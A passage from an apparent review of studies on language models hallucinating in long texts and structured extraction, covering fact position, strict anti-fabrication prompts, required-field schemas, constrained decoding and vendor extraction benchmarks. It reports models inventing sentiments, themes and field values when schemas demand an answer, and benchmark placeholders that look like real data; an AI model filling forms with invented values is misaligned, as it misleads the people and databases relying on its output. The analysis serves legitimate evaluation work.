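| GPT-5.4 mini | 250,000 | 66.7% |

Claude Fable 5 failed none of the claims, but it searched the text as a file with software tools, so its result isn't comparable. Gemini 3.5 Flash failed a third of them, although it never invented an answer in Eliav's test. The prompts were longer and the task was different, so the two results don't contradict each other, but you can't tell much about a model from a single rate. Similarly, GPT-5.5 failed fewer than 2% of the claims here, yet it hardly ever declined to answer from memory on AA-Omniscience.

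HALC-Bench can't show whether length causes these failures, because it tested each model at only one length. It would also give a perfect score to a model that always responded "not mentioned". Eliav's study is better evidence on closed models because it includes answerable questions and repeats 20 of them at every length.

A medical study tests the effect of text length more directly. In *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*, Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026) asked four open-weight models 1,000 questions about hospital histories that averaged 35,000 tokens and 30 admissions. Of these questions, 286 assumed something that the history doesn't support. The models handled 14.8% of the 286 correctly when they received the full history, and 33.5% when they received only facts that a search had selected for the question. Length may not be the only reason for the improvement, because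 another model had rewritten the history as short factual statements before the search, and replies that failed to generate counted as wrong. The result suggests that sending less text helps, but the models still handled most of the unsupported questions incorrectly.

### Where the facts lie

In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) examined whether the position of a fact matters. They inserted made-up facts about the characters into Honoré de Balzac's novel cycle *La Comédie humaine*, which is about two million tokens long, and shortened the text by summarizing it. Each 30-question quiz had ten questions about facts stated in the text, ten that required an inference and ten that the text did not answer. GPT-5 mini graded the replies and disagreed with a human on one of the 60 grades checked.

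The study tested four inexpensive models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. In the main experiment, all the facts were in one paragraph, which was placed at ten positions in texts of ten lengths, up to each model's maximum. Gemini and DeepSeek found nearly all the facts wherever the paragraph was. GPT-5 mini's score dropped to about 80% when the paragraph was exactly halfway through. Claude Haiku did best when the paragraph was near the beginning or end, a pattern researchers call "lost in the middle". Its accuracy on inferences fell to nearly 50% for facts in the middle.

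Real documents rarely contain every needed fact in one paragraph. A contract may name the parties on the first page, set the price in a schedule and limit liability somewhere in between. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili therefore scattered ten facts through a text of maximum length in nine different patterns. The table compares the average result for these patterns with the result when the facts are in a single paragraph of a text of the same length.

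| Model | Facts in one paragraph | Facts scattered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 81% |
| GPT-5 mini | 89% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99% | 98% |

Three of the four models found considerably fewer facts when the facts were scattered. The comparison between individual patterns is much less reliable. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili highlight that GPT-5 mini found all ten facts when most lay near the two ends of the text and none when most were clustered around the middle. They report a probability of about 1 in 100,000 that chance would produce such a difference. But that calculation treats the ten answers in a quiz as independent, when they all came from a single reply and would all fail together if something went wrong with it.

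They also attribute such failures to the difficulty of tracking dispersed facts. GPT-5 mini's results don't fit that explanation well. It found all ten facts when they were spread evenly and did worst when they were packed together in the middle, so for this model the facts' position seems to matter more than how widely they are spread.

### The cost of telling a model not to make things up

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili ran every quiz with two prompts. The standard prompt told the model to give the most logical answer it could infer if the story didn't state one. The stricter prompt added that if the information was neither stated nor implied, the model should answer "Not mentioned in the text or story", and ended with "Don't make it up."

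Each table cell gives the result with the standard prompt, then with the stricter one. The invention rate is the share of unanswerable questions that a model failed.

| Model | Facts found, all lengths | Invented, all lengths | Facts found, maximum length | Invented, maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.4% → 98.0% | 13.5% → 13.0% | 99% → 97% | 14% → 14% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.4% → 90.3% | 25.9% → 10.2% | 89% → 72% | 27% → 10% |
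| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% → 78.8% | 16.8% → 17.6% | 68% → 67% | 22% → 23% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99.4% → 98.7% | 13.3% → 8.8% | 99% → 97% | 16% → 13% |

Across all lengths, the stricter prompt lowered GPT-5 mini's correct extraction by about 0.4 points for each point drop in invention, and DeepSeek's by less than 0.2. At maximum length, the loss rose to a full point for GPT-5 mini and about 0.7 for DeepSeek. Gemini and Claude gained almost nothing from the stricter prompt at any length. GPT-5 mini's inference score fell even more than its extraction score, from 88% to 68% at maximum length.

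Whether the stricter prompt is worthwhile depends on how many fields are blank. For an invoice with seven filled fields and three blank ones, at GPT-5 mini's rates across all lengths, the stricter prompt would lose 0.43 correct values and prevent 0.47 inventions. At maximum length, it would lose 1.19 correct values and prevent 0.51 inventions. A company might still accept that for payment details, where a false entry does more harm than an empty one. On a form with few blanks, the stricter prompt would mostly discard correct values.

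The stricter prompt reduced extraction even more when the facts were scattered. Averaged over the nine patterns, it cut GPT-5 mini's invention rate from 30% to 9%, but the share of facts the model found fell from 72% to 49%. In two of the patterns, the model went from finding 60% of the facts to finding none, while its invention rate fell to zero. Those results would look perfect if only invention were measured. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this "faithfulness masking" and advise measuring invention and extraction together.

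The experiment doesn't show which part of the stricter prompt caused the improvement. Unlike the standard prompt, the stricter one told the models that they could decline, so the improvement may have come from that permission rather than from the ban on invention. This is plausible because, in Moon's tests on smaller models, permission to abstain had a large effect and a stricter threshold had almost none. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili suggest that a milder instruction would lose fewer correct answers but allow more inventions, though they did not test one. In structured extraction, the prompt's wording may matter less, because a schema that requires a value can override an instruction to leave a field empty.

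## Forms that demand an answer

A schema can mark a field as required, so any record without a value in that field is invalid. In *PhantomFill*, the independent researcher Usman (2026) tested what models enter in such fields when the input contains no answer. Usman gave thirteen models the same input and question and changed only the format of the reply.

### One question in three formats

The main test uses 40 made-up social media posts. Each includes engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply. The model is asked how people are reacting, which it can't know, so any concrete claim about their views counts as a fabrication.

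In the first format, the model writes two to four sentences of prose and can say that it has no replies to work from. The other two formats are forms in JSON, a notation that pairs each value with the name of its field. One form has an escape value for every field, and the other has none.

| Field | Form with escape values | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | A listed value or "insufficient evidence" | A listed value |
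| Main themes | A list or null | A list with a minimum number of items |
| Representative reaction | Text or null | Text |
| Level of controversy | A listed value or "insufficient evidence" | A listed value |

The forms were only part of the prompt, so a model could ignore them and reply in prose. Ordinary software scored the completed forms, and a judge model scored the prose. The judge flagged no fabrications in a control test where the posts came with real replies, and a second judge agreed with it 93% of the time.

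### What the models filled in

The table gives the share of trials in which each model made up a reaction. Each model had 40 trials per format, except Claude Opus 4.8, which had 53 with each form.

| Model | Prose | Form with escape values | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
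| Nine open-weight models, average | 91% | 94% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 made up a reaction in all 40 forms with required fields, but in only one of its 40 prose answers. For example, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had not been given. Only the format differed, so this is strong evidence that the form caused the fabrications.

Ten of the thirteen models fabricated 100% of the time when fields were required. The required form gives a model no valid way to say that it doesn't know the sentiment, so any model that fills it in as instructed must fabricate. The 100% therefore means that these ten always complied. Nine of them were the open-weight models, which have 0.8 to 26 billion parameters and had already made up reactions in most of their prose answers. The tenth, GPT-5.5, was the only model that went from almost never fabricating to always doing so.

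GPT-5.5 used the escape values every time, and Opus 4.8 did so nearly as often. The nine open-weight models mostly did not use them. Google's Gemma 4 26B did best of these nine but still fabricated in 60% of trials.

Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in the required form in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it could not do so honestly. Opus 4.8 refused in 39 of 53 trials. Sonnet 4.6 completed the form with made-up values in 90% of trials, but it made up values at almost the same rate in the other two formats, so the form can't be the main cause. Usman concludes from the Claude models that resistance depends on training, not size. The results rule out a simple relationship with size, but Usman compared finished models and had no information about how Anthropic trained them.

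Usman also told six of the models not to infer sentiment. When the fields were required, the instruction made no difference to GPT-5.5 or to three open-weight models. Microsoft's Phi-4 went from 100% to 0% by returning null in every field, even though the form did not allow null. With only ten trials per model, these results are suggestive at best, but they do show that a developer can't rely on a prompt instruction to make up for a schema without escape values.

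### How software enforces a schema

Many commercial systems don't leave compliance to the model. They use constrained decoding, in which software works out at each step which tokens could continue a valid record and blocks all the others. If p is the model's probability for a token and Z is the total probability of all the permitted tokens, then:

- new probability of a permitted token = p / Z
- new probability of any other token = 0

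Suppose a schema has a payment status field with the permitted values "paid", "overdue" and "disputed", and an invoice gives no status. The model's next-token probabilities are 70% for "unknown", 15% for "paid", 12% for "overdue" and 3% for "disputed". The software blocks "unknown", so Z, the total for the permitted values, is 0.30, and their probabilities become 50%, 40% and 10%. At a temperature of 0, the field is filled with "paid", and the record doesn't show that the model had put most of its probability on "unknown".

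Anthropic's *Structured outputs* guide says that constrained decoding will always produce the required fields, so the receiving software never has to handle a malformed record. The method also prevents values outside a fixed list, such as nonexistent diagnosis codes. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide tells developers to mark every field as required and to allow null as a second type for optional values. It also warns that the model may hallucinate if the input is unrelated to the schema. The guide's example allows null as a type but lists only "F" and "C" as permitted values. Under the general JSON Schema standard, null would have to be on that list too, so developers should check that their model can return it.

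Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that blocking tokens cannot lower the probability of the correct answer if the schema permits it. This is because the software divides the answer's probability by Z, which is never more than 1. They note that the proof fails when the schema excludes the correct answer, as it does for the invoice without a status. In that case, the probability of the correct answer drops from 70% to zero.

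### Why models leave the escape value unused

Usman repeated the test with constrained decoding on five open-weight models. Without escape values, the models fabricated in 98% to 100% of trials, which is almost inevitable with this method. With escape values, they still fabricated in every trial, and none ever used an escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction.

Constrained decoding makes an escape value possible but doesn't favor it over other permitted values. If a model assigns 80% to "paid" and 5% to "unknown", "paid" remains 16 times as likely after the software blocks other values. The five models had made up reactions in 82% to 100% of their prose answers, so they were unlikely to choose "insufficient evidence" just because it was on the list. Earlier parts of a form also influence later ones. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured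 Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) points out that a model writes each field name before its value, so the name's wording affects what follows. By the same logic, a model that has already written "positive" as the sentiment is more likely to go on to list themes than to return null.

The models did use the escape value 12 times for the level of controversy. Usman infers from this that they avoid it only when using it would mean giving up an answer. But nine of the 12 cases came from Qwen2.5 7B and three from Llama 3.1 8B, while the other three models never used it. Controversy may also be harder to guess, since 12,400 likes make a post look popular but are little help in judging how much people are arguing about it.

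In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) ran a similar test in which three small Qwen3 models had to pick the right software tool for a user's request from ten candidates, or answer "None". "None" was correct for 200 of the requests. Lee compared free answers of up to 256 tokens with answers constrained to one of the ten names or "None". The table shows how the constraint changed each model's accuracy on those 200 requests, in percentage points.

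| Model | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | −29.5 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −26.5 | −24.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | −8.8 | +1.5 |

Four of the six results are clear losses, and the other two are too small to distinguish from zero. When one of the tools was suitable, the constraint increased correct choices in all six cases. It therefore made the models more likely to name a tool, whether or not one fit. Part of the loss came from limiting the answer to one line, but this accounted for only 6 of the 29.5 points the smallest model lost in English.

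This does not contradict the proof by Nguyen and colleagues, even though "None" was always permitted, because the proof concerns one exact string and a model can decline in prose in many ways. Suppose a model starts its reply with "There" (as in "There is no suitable tool") with a probability of 35%, "No" with 20%, "None" with 5% and the name of a tool with 40%. In prose, it declines 60% of the time. If the software permits only "None" and the tool names, the probability of "None" rises from 5% to 5/45, or 11%, and the model names a tool the other 89% of the time.

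Lee's data fits this explanation. In an exploratory analysis, the share of probability that the constraint blocked strongly predicted the loss when that share was above about 48%, but not when it was lower. A company that runs its own model could record this share for each field and send records with high values to a person.

### Fixed lists and free text

Usman's second test uses 20 customer support tickets. Each lists details such as the priority and the number of previous contacts, but nobody has transcribed the customer's call. The form with required fields asks for the customer's sentiment, main complaints and a representative quote. GPT-5.5 again fabricated information in every form with required fields, but in none of the prose answers or forms with escape values.

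The individual fields differed sharply. GPT-5.5 chose a sentiment from the fixed list in 20 of 20 trials, for instance reporting that the customer was "frustrated" after seeing a high priority and three previous contacts. It made up complaints in 3 of 20 trials and a quote in none. A text field can hold a phrase like "no quote available", whereas a fixed list without an escape value has no room for one. (The paper's abstract says that the model quotes customers it never heard, which contradicts this result.)

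Usman treats lists with a minimum number of items like fixed choices, as fields where hedging is impossible. The 3 in 20 figure suggests that hedging is possible in these lists, since a list of text items can also contain a disclaimer. Disclaimers also cause a problem, because software that expects a quote will store "no quote available" as if the customer had said it. Null avoids this problem and is easier to count.

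Likewise, in the invoice schema, the model can at least write "not stated" in a required purchase-order field of type text, but it can't do that for a required payment status with three permitted values or a required total of type number.

### The remedy and its cost

Usman recommends adding an escape value to every required field that has a fixed list of values. The change takes one line of the schema, and with GPT-5.5 it eliminated fabrication and broke no forms. No other combination of model and format in the main test achieved both. The change did little for the open-weight models, so a company should measure how often its own model uses the escape value before relying on it.

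A developer can also let the model choose at the start between two forms, one for the data and one that only reports insufficient information. A reply in *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, suggests this to a user who reports that GPT-5.2 filled in an invoice form from empty input. The user could not reproduce the fault through OpenAI's API, so the thread is weak evidence of a problem, but the suggestion is sensible. It would help with a blank page or the wrong kind of document, though not with an invoice that lacks one field.

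Refusing to fill in the form, as Haiku 4.5 did, avoids fabrication but breaks software that expects JSON and can't process a paragraph of prose. On the support tickets, Opus 4.8 returned a small JSON object with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. This also violated the schema, but a developer could easily write software to recognize it. The system can detect either failure and send the document to a clerk, whereas a made-up answer such as "frustrated" goes straight into the database.

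Constrained decoding would also prevent a model from refusing in prose. Usman did not test any closed model with constrained decoding, so Haiku's 0% may not hold for a company that uses Anthropic's structured outputs.

An escape value could also lead a model to omit answers that are in the document. When Usman supplied the transcripts, all four closed models filled in the required form correctly in 20 of 20 trials, but that form had no escape values. The paper does not report how often models used an escape value unnecessarily, which a company would need to know to weigh the remedy against the answers it could lose.

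### How far the results reach

Nobody appears to have replicated PhantomFill, which has one author and uses short, template-generated English inputs covering only two kinds of document. The sample sizes matter less for the main contrast, because 40 fabrications in 40 trials give a 95% confidence interval of 91% to 100%, far above the interval of 0% to 13% for GPT-5.5's prose.

The rates for other documents are harder to predict. Sonnet 4.6 fabricated answers in 90% of the required forms about posts but refused all 20 about support tickets. The inputs also contained none of the requested information, whereas a real invoice contains most of what the schema requires. Sentiment is open to interpretation, so a model might guess it from a high priority but leave a bank account number blank. Usman also reached the closed models through their developers' command-line tools, which may add hidden instructions.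 Usman argues that these would only weaken the effect, but there is no way to check.

Other studies confirm that models differ widely in how readily they fill fields. In *SilentProbe* (2026), models called online services through forms with twenty parameters, including some whose values they could not know, such as a code marking their place in a list of results. Two models filled in an unknowable parameter in all 125 of their calls, while five others never did so in 72 calls. One model entered an asterisk in every field.

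A prompt that demands an answer may have the same kind of effect as a required field. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026) gave nine models 35 questions about Mexican regulations, with passages that lacked some or all of the answer, and told them to always answer. The models claimed that the passage supported an answer it did not contain in 38% of responses, and abstained in 9%. No human had checked the labels behind these figures, and the paper calls this its least validated result.

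### What a form costs when the answer is there

Formats can also affect accuracy on questions that do have an answer. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic problems. Asking for a format such as JSON lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it with constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Most of the recent closed models they tested lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format. Letting a model solve the problem in prose first and fill in the form afterwards recovered most of the loss.

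*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern on 200 school mathematics problems. Asking for JSON had almost no effect on accuracy, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points with Qwen3 8B, 4.4 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 with Llama 3.1 8B. Nguyen and colleagues, who tested eleven open models, attribute such losses to the prompt and the choice of format. They found that constrained decoding matched or improved accuracy when those stayed the same. The results probably disagree because the models and software differed, so the only reliable way to find out how enforcement affects a particular system is to test it with and without enforcement.

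These studies used reasoning problems, which need more intermediate steps than copying an invoice number. *SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark developed at Apple, is closer to extraction. Models fill in schemas from images of documents, charts, screens and everyday scenes. On about 1,200 of these tasks, six OpenAI and Google models scored 2 to 5 points lower on field accuracy when their developers' interfaces enforced the schema than when the schema was only in the prompt. Contextual AI's *ExtractBench* also found that enforcement can reduce accuracy on complex schemas.

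A valid record can still contain wrong values. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) reports that enforcing the schema made every record from five small models valid but did not fix errors of meaning. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this case "wrong answer, valid schema". Larger models have the same problem. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models. The overall leader, GPT-5.4, returned valid records 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were correct. The rest were not all hallucinations, because the scoring required an exact match and would reject "United States" where the answer key has "American".

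### Placeholders that look like data

SO-Bench takes a different approach to required fields that a model can't fill. Its prompt tells the model never to hallucinate and to enter a standard placeholder instead. If the schema specifies a default, the model uses that. Otherwise it follows these rules, adjusted where the schema sets limits:

| Type of field | Placeholder |
|---|---|
| Fixed list | The first permitted value |
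| Text | # |
| Number | 0 |
| True or false | False |
| Date | 1970-01-01 |

This helps a benchmark because every field has one predictable answer. Feng and colleagues used the same rules to create the reference answers, so a model earns credit for entering the placeholder. They also used the rules to prepare training data, so a model trained on it learns to fill gaps with the placeholder.

A "#" or a date in 1970 is easy to spot in a database and remove later, but a zero, a "false" or the first value on a list looks like extracted data. For example, a discount of 0 could mean that the supplier gave no discount or that the model could not read the figure.

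Fixed lists also bias the errors in one direction. Suppose a company processes 1,000 invoices, of which 500 are paid, 200 overdue and 100 disputed, while 200 give no status. If the model gives those 200 the first option on the list, and that option is "paid", the database will show 700 paid invoices, or 70%, although the true share among invoices with a stated status is 62.5%. If "disputed" is first, the disputed share will appear to be 30% instead of 12.5%. Random errors would partly cancel out over many records, but these all go the same way, so processing more invoices doesn't reduce the bias.

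Under SO-Bench's rules, a developer could prevent this by making "insufficient evidence" the first value in every list. The placeholder would then mark a missing answer, as null does, so anyone analyzing the data could exclude those 200 invoices.

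## Business documents with large schemas and long lists

The forms in *PhantomFill* had four values to fill in. A US tax return can have more than a thousand fields, and a list of a bankrupt company's creditors can contain tens of thousands of values. At that size, a model may fail to return a usable record or stop partway through the list.

Two unrelated benchmarks from 2026, both named *ExtractBench*, test such documents. Contextual AI published the smaller one in February, with 35 documents and five schemas. LlamaIndex, where Zhang and colleagues work, published the larger one in July, with 370 documents and 4,869 pages. Both companies sell document-processing software.

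### A schema with 369 fields

Contextual AI classifies each field as present if it holds a value, null if the model explicitly marked it as empty, or missing if its name doesn't appear in the output. A missing field is an omission if the answer key has a value for it, and a value is a hallucination if the key has null. Separating missing from null is useful because a null is an answer, whereas a missing field may only mean that the model stopped writing before reaching it.

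Contextual AI gave each document and its schema to six leading models of the time, two each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and asked for the whole record in a single reply. A record scored zero on every field if software couldn't read it or if it didn't fit the schema. Contextual AI reports only the share of valid records and the share of fields that passed, not how many errors of each kind the models made.

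| Documents | Fields in the schema | Average pages | Tokens in a full record | Valid records | Fields passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports results | 12 | 3 | 3,400 | 90% | 12.5% |
| Credit agreements | 13 | 137 | 900 | 67% | 56.3% |
| Research papers | 16 | 42 | 25,400 | 39% | 20.8% |
| Résumés | 31 | 3 | 3,200 | 62% | 18.4% |
| Company financial reports | 369 | 60 | 24,400 | 0% | 0% |

None of the models returned a valid record for any of the seven financial reports. In 19 of the 42 attempts, the model returned nothing. In 20, it put a comma before a closing bracket, as in {"revenue": 120,}, which strict JSON doesn't allow. The other three hit an input or output length limit.

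The 0% pass rate therefore doesn't show that the models invented financial figures. One model lost all 369 fields because of a stray comma, and Contextual AI did not score the contents of rejected records. The financial reports also dominate the overall result, because they account for 84% of all field checks. The pass rate was 4.6% across all documents, but 28% without these reports.

The number of fields doesn't fully explain the failures. The schema for research papers has only 16 fields, but one is the bibliography, which can have more than 100 entries, so a full record is as long as one for a financial report. Credit agreements are the longest documents but have the shortest records. The four OpenAI and Google models returned a valid record for every agreement and passed 84% of the fields, while the two Claude models returned nothing because of a 100-page limit on PDFs. The length of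 the output seems to matter more than the length of the document, although five schemas are too few to separate the possible causes. The low pass rate for sports results comes instead from their schema, which consists mostly of nested lists. A whole list can fail even if most of its values are right.

Constrained decoding prevents stray commas, but when Contextual AI repeated the test with it, the number of valid records fell from 107 to 77 out of 210. This was mainly because all three companies' interfaces rejected the résumé schema, which had produced 26 valid records without constrained decoding. The financial reports yielded no valid records in either test. On research papers, however, constrained decoding raised GPT-5.2's pass rate from 6% to 51%, so it can help when the interface accepts the schema.

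Another option is to request the record in parts. The open-source tool nfield divides a schema into groups of fields, finds the relevant text for each group and has the model write simple lines such as "total = 1284.50". Ordinary software then assembles the record. nfield's developer reports 81% accuracy on the same financial reports with Qwen3.6 27B, an open-weight model. That figure isn't comparable with Contextual AI's pass rates, because the developer scores values differently and used a newer model. It is still good evidence that the zeros came from requesting 369 fields in one reply, since a fairly small model could find most of the values.

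Schema size still causes complete failures in newer systems. LlamaIndex's *ExtractBench* includes 35 documents whose schemas have more than 150 fields, among them tax returns with over 1,300. Gemini 3.5 Flash returned nothing for any of the 35. Half of the 14 systems scored below 50%, largely because they rejected the schema. Qwen3.6 35B, another open-weight model, completed all 35 and scored 87.8%, so some systems can handle even 1,300 fields.

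### How LlamaIndex scores blank fields and lists

LlamaIndex's test covers 14 systems of three kinds. Six are models that receive the document and schema in a single call. Two are coding agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which can inspect the file, write programs and revise the record. The other six are commercial extraction services, including three versions of LlamaIndex's own LlamaExtract.

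Zhang and colleagues count null as an answer, so the ten-field invoice always has ten expected answers and ten returned ones, even if three of the answers are null. If a model invents a discount, it returns a wrong answer, which lowers precision, and misses the expected null, which lowers recall. If it invents two values and gets the other eight answers right, precision, recall and F1 are all 8/10.

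A model also scores 8/10 on all three measures if its only errors are two omitted values, or if it enters the due date as the delivery date and leaves the due date blank. For single-valued fields, LlamaIndex's scores therefore count errors without distinguishing between kinds. They also treat a missing field as null, so a system that never reached a field still gets credit if the field should be blank.

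Lists are scored differently because the number of records can vary. Suppose an invoice has four line items, each with a description, a quantity and a price, and a model leaves out the first. Comparing the lists by position would match every returned item with the wrong line. Zhang and colleagues instead use an algorithm that pairs the records so that as few cells as possible disagree. It matches the three returned items with the right lines, which gives a precision of 9/9 and a recall of 9/12.

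If the model returns all four items and repeats one, recall is 12/12 and precision is 12/15. If it drops one item and invents another, the algorithm pairs the invented item with the dropped one, and both measures are 9/12. A gap between precision and recall therefore shows that a system returned too few or too many records. When the number of records is right, wrong or invented values lower both measures equally.

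### Where the losses come from in long documents

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to 10 pages, 69.8% on those of 11 to 50 pages and 27.9% on longer ones. Codex scored 93.6% overall, but its score also fell, from 95.7% on short documents to 78.9% on long ones. The appendix of LlamaIndex's paper gives precision and recall separately.

| System | Precision, short | Recall, short | Precision, long | Recall, long |
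|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88.2% | 87.7% | 83.7% | 26.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 77.4% | 78.2% | 71.2% | 33.7% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 96.0% | 95.5% | 94.0% | 78.6% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 90.2% | 90.2% | 89.4% | 87.5% |
| Extend | 92.0% | 91.9% | 51.2% | 51.5% |
| Reducto | 94.1% | 94.4% | 92.0% | 92.1% |
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 96.6% | 96.5% | 94.3% | 94.5% |

Dividing recall by precision gives the number of values returned as a share of those expected, because the number of correct values cancels out. For Gemini on long documents, this is 26.5/83.7, or about 32%. Of every 100 values in the answer key, Gemini returned roughly 27 correctly and 5 incorrectly, and omitted the other 68. Codex returned about 79 correctly and 5 incorrectly, and omitted 16.

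These estimates are rough because the published figures are averages over documents. When a system failed to return a document, they also count its values as wrong, so the true share of wrong values is probably lower. But they leave little doubt that most of Gemini's loss on long documents comes from truncated lists. Roig's fabrication rates also rise in long prompts, but a truncated list omits values, which can happen even if every value the model writes is correct.

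Some of the wrong values are misreadings. On a poor scan of a list of 250 parties to a bankruptcy case, Codex ran words together and turned the email address "DOR@ALTO-INV.COM" into "DORALTOHNV.COM". The scoring is also strict about format, so the text "1,000" doesn't match the number 1000.

Precision and recall fell together for Extend, a commercial service, which suggests that it lost entire documents. LlamaIndex recorded ten timeouts for it across the whole benchmark. There are only 20 long documents, so each failure subtracts five points, and nine failures would explain almost all of the drop.

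Gemini's score on short documents also includes complete failures. Gemini returned nothing for about 21 of the 252 short documents, those with schemas of more than 150 fields. These failures account for about 8 of the 12 points it lost, so wrong, invented and omitted values in the other documents account for no more than about 4.

Scores differed most on tables with more than a thousand rows. The benchmark has 12 documents with such tables, including a list of unclaimed property with 26,725 rows. Every model that had to answer in a single call scored below 10% on them, and Gemini scored 1.5%. The agents Claude Code and Codex scored 87.8% and 78.9%. LlamaIndex's instructions encouraged both agents to write a program that reads the rows, so they didn't have to generate the whole list token by token.

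The same model can therefore score very differently depending on how a company uses it. Across all 370 documents, GPT-5.5 scored 88.7% in a single call and 93.6% in Codex, at four times the cost per page. Claude Opus scored 30.1% in a single call and 87.1% in Claude Code. Anthropic's smaller Haiku and Sonnet models scored within two points of Opus in single calls, which suggests a shared obstacle, such as rejected schemas, though the paper doesn't give the cause.

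A truncated list can be harder to notice than a rejected record because it is often valid JSON. A clerk who checks the first 50 extracted holdings against a fund's report may find no errors, even though the last 2,000 are missing. Comparing the number of rows, or the sum of their values, with a figure stated in the report would reveal the gap.

### Tests from rival companies

Extend's own benchmark for long lists, *LongArray-Extract* (Reyhan, Bajor and Hao, 2026), tested 11 systems on 45 documents: 25 bank statements, 12 lists of adverse events in clinical trials and 8 legal pleadings. The longest list has 2,200 entries. A document that a system fails to complete counts as 0%. GPT-5.5 completed all 45 but averaged only 31.6% accuracy, so its low score is due to the contents of its records. Reyhan and colleagues report that the models were often accurate early in a list, but that on longer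 lists they dropped the last rows, returned only a sample or ended the record early.

micro1's *LongExtractionBench* is harder, with 225 documents that average 358 pages and about 88,700 values each. Its public sample, LongExtract-50, has 50 of them. Reducto, another extraction company, paid for the benchmark. Unlike Extend, micro1 leaves unfinished documents out of its accuracy figures. GPT-5.5 completed 198 documents, with a precision of 95.8% and a recall of 52.7%. If the other 27 counted as zero, its recall would be 46%. Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 116, and its recall would fall from 71% to 36%.

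Leaving out unfinished documents favors systems that fail on the hardest ones, so micro1 also compared the systems on the 61 documents that all of them completed. On these mostly shorter documents, GPT-5.5 had 95.4% precision and 77.8% recall, so it still missed far more rows than it got wrong.

In all three tests, the top-scoring product came from the company that made or paid for the test. The next table gives F1 for LlamaIndex's long documents, accuracy for Extend's test and recall for micro1's, with unfinished documents counted as zero. The measures and product settings differ, so only scores in the same column are comparable. For LlamaIndex, each column shows the score of its best product in that test.

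| Maker of the product | LlamaIndex's test | Extend's test | micro1's test for Reducto |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaIndex | 94.4% | 47.2% | 70% |
| Extend | 51.3% | 99.2% | 87% |
| Reducto | 92.0% | 97.4% | 99.6% |

A buyer could draw opposite conclusions about LlamaIndex and Extend from these tests. The evidence that Reducto handles long lists well is stronger, because Reducto came second in both competitors' tests.

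LlamaIndex launched its benchmark with Agentic Plus, the version of LlamaExtract that ranks first on it. According to LlamaIndex's *Introducing ExtractBench*, the answer key does not rely on any single extraction system, including LlamaIndex's own. For many of the real documents, though, a value could enter the key without human review if several extraction systems agreed on it, so an error they shared would count as correct. People checked every field of the 169 scanned forms.

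Agentic Plus scored 95.6% overall, two points more than Codex. The 20 long documents make up 5% of the benchmark but contribute about 0.8 of those two points, so a different mix of documents would change the size of the lead. LlamaIndex also ran Codex at low reasoning effort, which may have lowered Codex's score. These details affect the comparison between the two products, but they don't explain why Gemini returned less than a third of the expected values.

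The finding that single calls truncate long lists holds regardless of which product ranks first. All these companies sell an alternative to single calls, so they share an interest in the finding. But LlamaIndex's and micro1's results both show high precision and low recall, and output limits are a simple mechanical cause. In micro1's test, 67 of Claude's 109 failures occurred because it reached its output limit. (One of micro1's tables swaps the totals for Claude and Gemini.) LlamaIndex has also published its documents and scoring code, so others can check its result. The size of the loss depends on the documents, and few companies need to extract lists with 26,725 rows.

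### Dense forms

Most systems did well on invoices and receipts. On LlamaIndex's 17 examples, Claude Code scored 99.2%, Codex 98.2% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 97.1%. Scores varied more on the wider group of dense documents, most of which are forms full of labels, checkboxes and blanks. Agentic Plus scored 95.5% on this group, Codex 95.4%, Qwen3.6 35B 93.1%, Reducto 87.5% and Claude Code 82.4%. Claude Code's score is low partly because it returned nothing for many of the large schemas.

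Zhang and colleagues name invented values in blank fields as the typical error on such forms, but they don't publish a count of them. Codex scored 95.1% on the 194 documents tagged as dense forms, so it invented values in at most about 5% of the fields. Even so, if a fifth of the fields were blank and every error were an invention, Codex would have filled about a quarter of the blank fields.

LlamaIndex notes that a system may also put a real value in the wrong field. The two errors can occur together. In a payment notice from Medi-Cal, California's public health insurance program, each claim has a status, such as "APPROVES", but the status of each service line is blank. The extraction service Datalab copied the claim's status into the blank field below it. Under Contextual AI's rule, this would be a hallucination, even though the value is in the document. GPT-5.4 Nano made a different mistake,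 entering the column heading "RECIPIENT NAME" as the patient's name.

One extraction error can cause many others. While extracting data from a Texas form on the disposal of water from oil and gas wells, Google's Gemma 4 26B left one line blank and then entered each of the following numbers one line too low.

| Field | On the form | Gemma's output |
|---|---|---|
| Water, producing | 49,412 | 49,412 |
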